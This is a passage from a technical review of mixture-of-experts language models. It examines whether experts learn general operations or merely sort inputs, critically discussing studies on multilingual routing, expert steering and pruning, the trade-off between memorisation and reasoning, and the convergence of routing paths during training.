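They took sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations, in English and 12 other languages, and ran them through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. A translation has different tokens in a different order, so they couldn't match individual tokens. Instead, they averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in a sentence, which gives a list q with one average weight per expert. For each layer, they compared the list for a translated sentence with the list for its English version:

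divergence = JS(q₁, q₂) / [log₂ E − ½(H(q₁) + H(q₂))]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier to score experts, E is the number of experts, and H is entropy, which is higher when a list spreads its weight over more experts. Later layers concentrate their weight on fewer experts, which alone would raise the divergence. The denominator corrects for this.

For example, suppose a layer has four experts. The English sentence splits its weight equally between experts 1 and 2, and the translation between experts 1 and 3. JS is then 0.5, the denominator is 2 − 1 = 1, and the divergence is 0.5. If the two sentences shared no experts, the divergence would be 1.

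Expert routing for other languages differed greatly from routing for English in the first and last layers, and much less in the middle. This pattern was clearest in the Qwen model. OLMoE, which trained mainly on English, showed it clearly only for languages it handles reasonably well, such as French and Chinese. Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't explain why Phi-3.5-MoE sent every language to the same few experts in its first layer.

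We would expect this pattern from a model organised like the nine modules in the notation task. Early layers would convert each language to a common form, middle layers would work on that form, and late layers would write the answer in the right language. When the researchers compared English text on mathematics and medicine with general English text, they found a weaker, opposite pattern, in which routes differed most in the middle layers. Those layers therefore seem to sort tokens more by subject or task than by language.

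They also looked for experts that specialise both in a task and in languages other than English, and found none. They take this as strong evidence that the models separate language from task. For gpt-oss-20b, the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Of its 768 experts, 9 met the threshold for mathematics and 63 met it for other languages. If we picked 9 of the 768 at random, there would be about a 46% chance that none of them were among the 63.

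The models also answered reading questions about the same FLORES passages more accurately in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

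Even a strong correlation between unusual routes and poor answers has several possible explanations. A language with little training text might get both, without one causing the other. Related languages such as Bengali and Assamese also have similar routes, so part of the pattern reflects how close a language is to English. Bandarkar and colleagues found, however, that such relationships explain only a small part of it.

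### Sending other languages to the experts used in English

An intervention can rule out some of these explanations because it changes the routing while the training data and the weights stay the same. If the answers improve, the original routing was part of what held them back. Bandarkar and colleagues intervened as follows:

1. For each expert, they calculated the share of tokens that select it in English mathematics problems and subtracted the share that select it in general English text.
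2. They kept the experts for which the difference exceeded a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. They gave the model problems in other languages and raised the router scores of those experts in the middle layers. The "soft" version added half the standard deviation of the layer's scores, and the "hard" version raised the expert's score to the top.

They did the same with medical text. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in languages other than English. The mathematics test, MGSM, has 250 school-level word problems in each language.

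| Model | Maths, original | Maths, steered | Medicine, original | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. In mathematics, scores rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language and fell in five. The largest gain was for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b, from 52.4% to 62.0%, and the largest loss was for Thai in the Qwen model, from 84.8% to 80.4%. The paper gives two final scores for the Qwen model in Bengali, which started at 77.6%. The score is 82.4% in the opening illustration but 79.6% in the full results, a gain of either 12 or 5 correct answers out of 250.

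Giving the boosted experts more weight lowered mathematics scores in English by 0.4 to 2.4 points in the three models, so the extra weight does not always improve mathematics. This fits the idea that the router already uses these experts well in English but too little in other languages, although the Qwen model had little room to improve on its 95.2% in English.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of experts and layers matters. Boosting task experts in layers slightly outside the middle region reduced accuracy substantially. Boosting experts that specialise in other languages, or intervening at random, also made the models worse. Bandarkar and colleagues describe these comparisons without giving scores, so it's hard to judge how closely each one matched the successful intervention.

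The improvement closed only about 5% to 13% of the gap between English and the average of the other languages. The threshold and the strength of the intervention also varied between models and tasks. If the researchers picked the settings that scored best on the test problems, that choice could account for part of a gain of one or two points.

It is also unclear what the boosted experts contribute. In gpt-oss-20b, the hard intervention applied the chosen experts to every token, although the model used some of them on as few as 35% of tokens in English mathematics. An expert for one operation should help mainly where that operation is needed, so an improvement from using it everywhere could mean that the experts push the model towards a generally more mathematical style of answer. Word problems in every language also contain digits, so an expert might help in Bengali by processing symbols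 that look the same in English.

The transfer account predicts that experts chosen on English problems will help in other languages. The classification account predicts that they won't if each category includes a language, such as "mathematics in English", but that they will if the category is broader, such as "school mathematics in any language". The gains are therefore evidence against narrow solutions for each language, but not against narrow solutions for each kind of problem. The models had also probably seen mathematics in most of these languages during training, so the test doesn't involve held-out combinations of subject and language.

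*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also places language-specific processing in the early and late layers. It reports consistent improvements from steering a language towards the middle-layer experts of the dominant language in its family. Athmaram and colleagues found that steering towards a concept using only the few experts shared by its Chinese and English words had some effect, but much less than steering across all the middle layers. The effect was 2 to 4 times that of a random path with the shared experts alone, compared with 17 to 28 times with all the middle layers.

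*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others to find the experts that a correct answer depends on. Disabling those experts often made the model lose the answer. Disabling experts found for a different question had a success rate only 2 to 3% above that of disabling random experts, so the method rarely picked experts that every question depends on. Disabling experts worked much less well on questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The paper tentatively suggests that knowledge expressed consistently across languages is harder to remove. This could be because several experts hold copies of the same fact, in which case the model could answer correctly in many languages without reusing the same expert.

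### Better routes for hard mathematics

Unlike the multilingual experiment, where the researchers chose which experts to boost, Yoon and colleagues searched for better experts token by token. They let a model solve hard competition problems and kept only solutions with a correct final answer. At each token of these solutions, they added random noise to the router scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and picked the top k, repeating this 32 times to get alternative sets of experts. For each set, they ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability it gave to the solution's next token.

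In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made almost no difference on the 79% of tokens where the alternative sets of experts gave the next token an average probability above 90%. On the 7% of tokens where that average was 50% or less, the router's choice gave the next token a probability of 40.2%, and the best of the 33 sets gave it 60.6%. The corresponding gap in the other three models was between 12 and 25 percentage points.

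On these hard tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 in only 0.8% of cases, below the 3% expected by chance. But it was among the best ten in 36.7% of cases, slightly above the 30% expected. Both could be true if the random alternatives vary widely and the router's choice is usually close to the middle. The router therefore wasn't systematically picking bad experts.

The measure also treats the token that came next as the right one. Even when the model solved the problem, that token may have been an unlikely choice where another would have worked as well. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the possible gains from better routing.

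The retraining experiment mentioned earlier trained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and left every expert frozen. It used about 2,200 correct solutions per model. Whenever a sampled set of experts predicted the next token better than the router's current choice, training raised the router's scores for experts found only in the sampled set and lowered its scores for those found only in the current set. Training gave more weight to larger improvements.

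They then tested the Qwen model and gpt-oss-20b on 90 problems from two other competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 160 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one correct answer within K attempts was higher with the new router for most values of K. The gains were small, and Yoon and colleagues present them only as a check that routing can make a difference. Their margins of error cover the randomness of repeated attempts but not the choice of problems, so we can't tell how well the gains would hold on another competition.

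The results for the new router are also mixed. On fixed solutions written with the old router, the new one picked the best set of experts for 1.9% of hard tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the correct next token on hard tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Which tokens count as hard depends on the router, so the two groups aren't exactly the same, but these results don't clearly show that the new router fixed the tokens it was meant to fix.

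Another router-only experiment gave gains of a similar size. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to the routers in the last three layers of three models. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 80.1% to 81.8% in Mixtral, from 84.6% to 84.9% in a DeepSeek model and from 81.2% to 82.1% in a Qwen model. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, Mixtral got slightly worse.

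Better routing to existing experts doesn't necessarily count as transfer. Suppose a model has sixteen narrow experts for the sixteen trained pairs in the notation task, and its router sometimes sends XII + IV to the expert for binary addition. Retraining the router could fix that mistake and raise accuracy, but each expert would still work only on its own pair, and the model would still have no expert for XII × IV.

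A gain from retraining the router is evidence of transfer only if the newly chosen experts help with a kind of token they did not learn from during training. Checking this would require knowing which tokens those experts normally process. Competition mathematics is also a familiar category for both models, and the router was retrained on problems of the same general type as the test, so a small gain is compatible with the classification account.

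### Unfamiliar styles of image

Vision researchers test new categories of input more directly, in a task called domain generalisation. A model might learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then have to recognise the same kinds of object in sketches. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) made an early claim that routing helps with this problem.

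This test is harder in one way than the held-out combinations in the notation task, because a whole style is missing from training, as if the model had to add numbers in a fifth notation. Success could also come from the shared layers, or from earlier training on a larger collection that included sketches.

Sorting alone could also produce good results on the missing style. A router might send a sketch to an expert for cartoons because both have strong outlines, much as Nowlan and Hinton's system handled a new speaker by finding the most similar group of voices. The cartoon expert's rule would then work beyond cartoons, but perhaps only on similar styles. To support the transfer account, a mixture of experts would have to outperform a comparable dense model on the missing style, and lose that advantage when researchers disabled experts that had learned to recognise the same objects in other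 styles.

### Removing the experts for one domain

If an expert's solution works only in one domain, removing that expert should hurt performance only in that domain. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) tests this. It ranks experts by their routing scores on mathematics, coding and science, removes those in the top 128 for one domain but neither of the others, and then tests the model on all three.

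| Experts removed | Maths (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Maths only | 67.3% | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Coding only | 78.7% | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 61.1% | 59.1% |

The model lost 7.6 to 11.8 points in the domain whose experts were missing. In the other domains, its scores changed by at most 2.3 points in either direction. The classification account predicts this pattern, but the transfer account does not. For example, under the transfer account, removing an expert for careful deduction should hurt mathematics, coding and science together.

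But the way the researchers selected experts makes this result likely whether experts generalise or only classify their inputs. They removed only experts that ranked lower in the other two domains, so they would probably have kept an expert for an operation that all three domains need. The removed experts could also have held facts useful only in science, such as the properties of chemicals, even if other experts hold general operations.

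The model also kept between 83% and 88% of its original score in the affected domain. Experts that rank highly in several domains, or other experts that the router chose instead, could account for much of that remaining score. The results show that some experts matter mainly in one domain, but not that most of the model's ability in that domain depends on them.

A more drastic test keeps only the experts that one domain needs. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports that removing experts barely lowers performance on coding when coding data is used to choose which experts to keep. Performance collapses, however, when experts are removed from a general model that is then tested across all domains. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing half of the experts in a Phi model for one domain at a time, and finds that the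 drop in performance depends on both the domain used for selection and the domain tested.

Near-perfect coding with half the experts shows that the other half are unnecessary for that test, but not that the remaining experts work only on code. They might contain general operations but lack the facts needed for a medical exam. A more informative test would use problems that need no specialist facts. For example, the same logic puzzle could be written as a program and as a story, to check whether the experts kept for code can still solve the story.

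Hu and colleagues tried to separate an expert's association with a domain from its influence on the model's predictions. They called an expert a domain expert if the router selected it often and confidently on that domain's text. To find "driver" experts, they changed each expert's router score slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This second measure is causal, but it doesn't show that an expert's influence is limited to one domain.

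They then multiplied the scores of the chosen experts by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. In the DeepSeek model, reducing the scores of domain experts lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 84.6% to 81.3%, and reducing those of driver experts lowered it to 75.8%. On MMLU, reducing the scores of domain experts had the larger effect, lowering accuracy from 47.6% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for driver experts.

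Both accounts predict these losses, because an expert that helps with mathematics should do so whether its solution is narrow or general. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of adjusting each domain's experts only on that domain, so they have no results from other domains to compare. Their results are also inconsistent. Raising the scores of domain experts and of driver experts gave exactly the same mathematics accuracy in all three models, although lowering them gave different results. For Mixtral on the emotion test, the text and the table differ on which group of experts caused the larger loss.

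Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They also describe a way to steer a model towards these experts that performs well on both the target domain and others. If boosting one domain's experts improved answers in another domain that needs the same operations, that would support the transfer account, but merely doing no harm there would fit both accounts.

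Removing a single expert may be too weak a test. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B's router had selected on prompts about religion, and compared this with removing a different expert. The probability of religious words differed by only 0.26 percentage points between the two cases, and the margin of error included zero, possibly because other experts made up for the loss.

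Zhou and colleagues removed far more, and chose individual neurons rather than whole experts. For each kind of text, they disabled the 10% of neurons in every layer with the highest importance scores. Disabling the neurons that ranked highest on multiple-choice mathematics almost eliminated the models' ability to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 68.2% to zero in OLMoE. Disabling a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 15.9 points in any of the six models tested.

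This looks like reuse, because the neurons chosen on one format were essential in another. The two formats share about a third of their top neurons, and these might carry out the arithmetic. But Zhou and colleagues tested each model only on tasks that matched the subject of the removed neurons, so the removal might also have destroyed the model's ability to write code or ordinary prose.

A single wrong step can also spoil a written solution. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its scores on two coding tests and a harder mathematics test fell to 0.6% or less. On two Chinese multiple-choice exams, this randomly pruned model scored only about nine points lower than a version that had lost the least important 25% of its neurons. General damage can therefore bring a written mathematics score close to zero without any loss specific to arithmetic.

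## Do added experts help a model reason, or only remember more?

If each expert holds narrow solutions, adding experts should mainly let a model store more of them, which should improve its recall of facts more than its reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compares the two abilities using proofs and experiments on models of many sizes. As the researchers added experts without changing the number of active parameters, memory kept improving while reasoning levelled off.

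### A limit that more experts can't remove

Their theory starts with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines. The model reads a list of the lines and must determine whether a path of exactly two steps leads from a fixed start to a fixed end, or equivalently, whether the start and end share a neighbour. The model is a one-layer transformer, so attention has to compress the whole list into a single vector before the router and the experts can use it. The length of that vector is the model's width.

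To solve the problem on a graph with V vertices and an input of N tokens, a mixture-of-experts model needs a width of at least about V / log N, however many experts it has. A dense model of width V can solve it. A dense layer of width m has about m² parameters, and a mixture of the same width with K experts has about K times as many, so at equal total size the mixture has to be narrower by a factor of √K.

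Ignoring constant factors, if V and N are both 1,024, the minimum width is 1,024/10, or about 102. A mixture with 256 experts and the same total size as the dense model has a width of only 1,024/16 = 64, so it can't solve the problem.

But the proof puts no limit on what happens after attention. Whatever the experts calculate, the model would still fail because the vector is too short to hold the information they need. The result is about width, so it would hold even if all the experts had learned general operations. It also covers only one-layer models.

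Another theorem deals with pure memory. The model has to learn n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. The router can split the sequences about evenly, and each expert then memorises its own share. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes

active parameters ≈ n/K + Km, total parameters ≈ n + Km

With a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the mixture-of-experts model has about a million parameters but uses only 20,000 of them on each input. A dense model also needs about a million, and uses them all every time. The labels are random, so there is no general rule to learn, and no model can do better than store separate answers. As with Chen and colleagues' clusters, the theorem shows that sorting inputs among experts works well when no better method is available.

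### Phone books, shortest paths and ordinary text

Small trained models showed the same contrast. Jelassi and colleagues had models memorise phone books of up to three million invented names and numbers, and recorded the largest book that each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The mixtures ran only two experts per token but recalled as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters. One mixture with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

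In the reasoning test, models trained on a million graphs and then had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 vertices. Adding experts didn't consistently improve accuracy, and the number of active parameters predicted accuracy better than the total number did.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens, some models on general text and others on mathematics. The mixtures roughly matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions, but did worse on commonsense questions and mathematics. This comparison is demanding because a dense model of the same total size does far more computation per token.

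But among models that predicted new text equally well, the mixtures were better at recalling facts and about as good at reasoning.

The mathematics models also showed a more direct sign of memorisation. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on as many similar test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between the two accuracies was larger for mixtures than for dense models of the same total size. A larger gap can come from better recall of the training problems, worse performance on new ones, or both.

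### When more experts make reasoning worse

Extra experts can also lower reasoning scores. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always improved text prediction. It also improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of facts, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but could then fall as the number of experts kept growing.

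(Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of memory, while Jelassi and colleagues include it among their tests of reasoning. The boundary between the two abilities is not very firm.)

A designer who looked only at overall performance could miss this decline. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that total parameters alone account for 93% of the variation in its models' performance, compared with 64% for active parameters. It recommends making the total parameter count as large as the constraints allow, while having few experts but activating many of them at a time.

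Nakamura and colleagues relate the decline in mathematics to the amount of training data. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of every expert. For 125 billion tokens, the best size is therefore about 6 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models spread the same text over too many experts, which leaves each one short of data. By the same ratio, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need 32 trillion tokens, although we can't tell from these experiments whether the ratio holds at that size.

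The amount of computation per token mattered too. Sparser models were better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models were better when many were. Two programming tests showed a similar pattern. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models with more active experts also reasoned better.

Activating more experts only after training did not have this benefit. A model trained with two of its 128 experts active still performed best overall with two. The classification account could explain this, because the third and fourth experts would have no suitable solution for the token. But the later layers had also never received a sum of four experts' outputs during training, so even useful experts might not have helped.

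Further training by reinforcement learning raised scores on GSM8K but did not remove the decline. Sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common one did not remove it either. According to the paper's abstract, neither method alters the trend, but there is a partial exception in an appendix. As the number of sampled answers increased, the decline gradually shrank with eight active experts, though it grew with two.

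Nakamura and colleagues also trained one model, with 16 experts and two active, for eight times as long:

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K that tests robustness. Factual recall nearly doubled, while performance in mathematics improved only slightly. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to a shortage of good mathematical text, since most of the added tokens came from the general web. The number of tokens per parameter is therefore only a rough guide to whether the experts have enough of the right data.

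A gap between memory and reasoning can also appear without any change to the experts, so it doesn't by itself show that the experts are narrow. Nakamura and colleagues varied the learning rate and the size of the starting weights in models with 16 experts. Among models that reached the same training loss, those with lower learning rates and smaller starting weights scored higher on reasoning but about the same on memory.

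### Training on the same text many times

If experts run short of data, repeating the data should affect mixtures more than dense models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, using models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. Each comparison held total training tokens and active parameters fixed and varied how often the text repeated.

Without repetition, the mixtures predicted new text better than the dense models. In the smallest models, the mixtures started to get worse at four repetitions and the dense models at about eight. At 32 repetitions, the dense models were ahead.

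Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because routes settle early. After 10% of training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one saved copy of the model to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore repeatedly sees much the same share of a small dataset. Training for 32 passes over the data instead of one also multiplied the damage from removing a single expert by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128.

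This supports the first premise of the argument that experts sort inputs without generalising, which is that an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. But the harm from repetition rose mainly with total size. A dense model with 200 million parameters, which has no routing, deteriorated at a rate between those of two mixtures with 158 million and 244 million total parameters. Routing may therefore not be the main cause of the overfitting.

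Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced both the overfitting and the damage from removing an expert. With enough dropout, mixtures did better than dense models even at 64 repetitions. Jha and colleagues conclude that dropout doesn't change how early routes settle, so they suspect that the overfitting comes mainly from what the experts learn. But they also report that at 64 repetitions, routes were less settled with dropout than without it, which makes it harder to separate the effect of early routing from the effect of what the experts learn. Their main results are about predicting new text, not reasoning.

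### Other explanations for weaker reasoning

The classification account can explain these results. A router can divide facts among many experts, so adding experts gives the model room to store more of them. A mathematics problem may need several operations in a new order, and solutions that work only within one category of input might not combine. Adding experts could make this worse, because each expert might then see fewer examples of a given operation.

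The same results could occur even if the experts learn general operations rather than solutions specific to a category, because other factors could weaken the model's reasoning. At equal total size, a mixture has a shorter hidden state than a dense model, so less information reaches each expert. It also does less computation per token. And an expert trained on too few examples may learn a general operation badly.

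The classification account doesn't even clearly predict the decline on GSM8K. Nakamura and colleagues' training data included GSM8K's training problems and many synthetic problems based on them, so the test problems were new cases from a familiar category, which narrow experts should handle well. When the researchers removed that data, scores fell but the effect of sparsity stayed the same, at least before reinforcement learning. Even without that data, the training text probably still included other school mathematics.

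None of these benchmarks tests combinations held out of training separately. Zhao and colleagues came closer to doing so when they found, according to Nakamura and colleagues, that activating more experts can improve generalisation to new combinations. This suggests that sets of experts can work together on new combinations, although the extra computation could also explain the improvement.

Many strong reasoning models use experts, which suggests that the design doesn't prevent good reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's report describes a recent example, DeepSeek-V4, and Nakamura and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as earlier ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its parameters at a time, yet it solved nearly all the English problems in Bandarkar and colleagues' mathematics test. But a high score doesn't show how much of the reasoning happens in the routed experts, or whether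 their operations would work in an unfamiliar category.

### Routes that keep changing after the loss settles

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, examined ten copies of OLMoE, saved at even intervals during training, to look for a shift from remembering the training text to handling new problems. Comparisons between finished models don't show how one model makes this shift. Grokking is a delayed improvement in which a network fits its training data early but gets good at new examples only much later. Earlier studies had mostly found it in small networks trained many times on the same data.

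Li and colleagues took 10,000 training samples from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry. They count a sample as memorised from step t if two conditions hold at t and at every later saved copy:

1. The model's prediction loss on the sample is below a threshold ε.
2. The loss is within 0.05 of its final value.

They chose ε separately for each domain, so that between 20% and 25% of the samples qualified before the last saved copy.

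"Memorised" is a misleading name for these samples, because the model may never have needed to memorise some of them. OLMoE trained on most of its text only about once, so the loss on a sample can become low before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the model interpolating or combining what it has already learned, which other researchers might call generalisation.

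To measure generalisation, the researchers lightly trained each saved copy of the model to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks. They grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, and matched each group with training samples on similar subjects. In the four mathematics pairs they show, test accuracy jumped well after the training loss had settled. The jump is sharp partly because each group consists of questions the model began to get right at the same time.

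### Measuring the distance between two paths

Li and colleagues then followed the memorised samples' paths through the experts. For each layer, they ranked the experts by their average router weight over all the tokens in a sample. They took experts from the top of the ranking until their weights added up to more than 0.7, and joined the lists from all the layers into one sequence. The distance between two samples is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's sequence into the other's.

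For example, suppose a model has two layers of four experts:

| Sample | Weights in layer 1 (experts 1–4) | Weights in layer 2 (experts 1–4) | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.15, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.72 | 3, 1, then 4 |
| B | 0.40, 0.15, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 | 1, 3, then 4, 2 |

If we count each expert as one symbol, the distance is 3, because two edits swap experts 1 and 3 and one insertion adds expert 2 at the end.

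The example also shows two weaknesses of the measure. First, the samples use the same two experts in the first layer, but reversing their order counts as two edits, the same as replacing both experts. Second, if sample B's weight on expert 4 later rose from 0.50 to 0.75, expert 2 would drop out of the path and the distance would fall to 2, although expert 4 already had the highest weight for B in that layer. Paths can therefore seem to converge because the router concentrates its weights.

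Li and colleagues tested for a related effect by comparing distance with how evenly the router spread its weights. Across about 140,000 pairs of samples, evenness explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The trend was the same when they varied the 0.7 cut-off between 0.5 and 0.8.

Early in training, most samples had nearly identical routing paths. The paths moved apart as the model learned, then came closer together again after the loss on the samples had almost stopped changing. This shows that the model was still reorganising its routing at that stage.

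After the loss settled, paths converged most in the early layers and less in the later ones, but moved further apart in the final layer. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers build representations that many inputs can share, while later layers keep more flexibility for particular tasks.

### How well the distance predicts test scores

In all four domains, saved copies with a shorter average distance between paths tended to have higher test accuracy. The table gives the correlations, where −1 means that accuracy rises in a perfect straight line as the distance falls.

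| Domain | Path distance | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

These correlations rest on very few points. Li and colleagues had ten saved copies of the model and used only those from after accuracy began rising steadily. The rank correlation for mathematics, −0.9487, is exactly what four copies in perfect order would give if two of them tied. With so few points, anything that changed steadily during training, including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with accuracy. The paper also reports 10,000 test samples per domain, but its coding test, HumanEval+, has only 164 problems.

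Li and colleagues found similar trends in a model with 55 million parameters, so the pattern isn't unique to OLMoE. Their second measure, how smoothly a sample's routing changes from one layer to the next, correlated equally strongly with accuracy, but those correlations also rest on few data points. To show that path distance does more than track training progress, researchers could compare several models at the same stage of training and check whether those with shorter distances score higher.

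### Shared operations or coarser sorting?

Paths might converge because samples that require the same operation begin to share the expert that performs it. They might also converge because the router gets better at distinguishing domains and routes all samples from the same domain in similar ways.

Li and colleagues' comparison between domains somewhat supports the second explanation. The distance between the paths of mathematics and code samples went up and down during training without steadily falling. If experts were becoming shared tools for both subjects, we might expect those paths to converge too. But each path averages over a whole sample, so the many tokens that differ between a proof and a program could easily hide a few shared steps.

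The convergence was also strongest in the early layers, although we would expect to find shared operations more in the middle layers. In the multilingual experiments, early routing depended heavily on the language of the text, while the middle layers seemed to be shared more across languages. Convergence in the early layers could mean that the router had begun to treat mathematical symbols and vocabulary more consistently.

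Better test scores don't prove that added experts help a model reason, because coarser sorting could also raise them. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a design that makes routing in neighbouring layers more similar, which concentrates tokens on fewer paths. Each path then gets more training examples, and the paper reports faster learning and greater robustness. The paths in this design group tokens by linguistic function, as they do in an ordinary mixture. An expert trained on more examples of a category could improve on new cases in that category without learning anything that works elsewhere.

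*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also associates a broader set of cooperating experts with better generalisation. It counts an expert as key to a task if the model uses it often enough on that task, and finds that the proportion of key experts grew as OLMoE trained. But a larger set of experts might serve every example of one task and still be useless for other tasks.

Li and colleagues' own theory shows why the path alone is not enough. They prove a bound on a simple mixture's error on new examples, and the bound is lower when the similarities between samples have a simpler structure. The similarity between two samples x and x′ is

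Σ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′) Kⱼ(x, x′), summed over the experts j

Here gⱼ is the routing weight of expert j, and Kⱼ measures how similarly that expert treats the two samples. If the router gives all the weight to the same expert for both samples, their similarity is 1 when Kⱼ is 1 and 0 when Kⱼ is 0. Path distance depends only on the routing weights, so it can't distinguish these two cases. It also can't distinguish the single-rule model from the patchwork model. The theory assumes a frozen router and experts that stay close to their starting weights, so it doesn't explain why paths converge during training.

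*Ban&Pick* (2025) reports that about 60% of OLMoE's routing decisions had settled after 1% of its training. But as mentioned earlier, the neurons inside the experts kept changing in importance. To check whether shifts in routing were the cause, Zhou and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive saved copies of the model in which at most 5% of the routing load had moved between experts, but the rankings of neurons by importance had a correlation below 0.90. Of the 240 pairs they found in OLMoE, 209 met both conditions again on a separate set of texts. Over all of pre-training, the correlation between the first and last neuron rankings was only 0.34.

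These changes inside experts could turn several narrow procedures into one general operation or refine each procedure separately. Researchers could find out which by taking copies of the model saved during training and repeating the neuron comparison that separates the two toy models.
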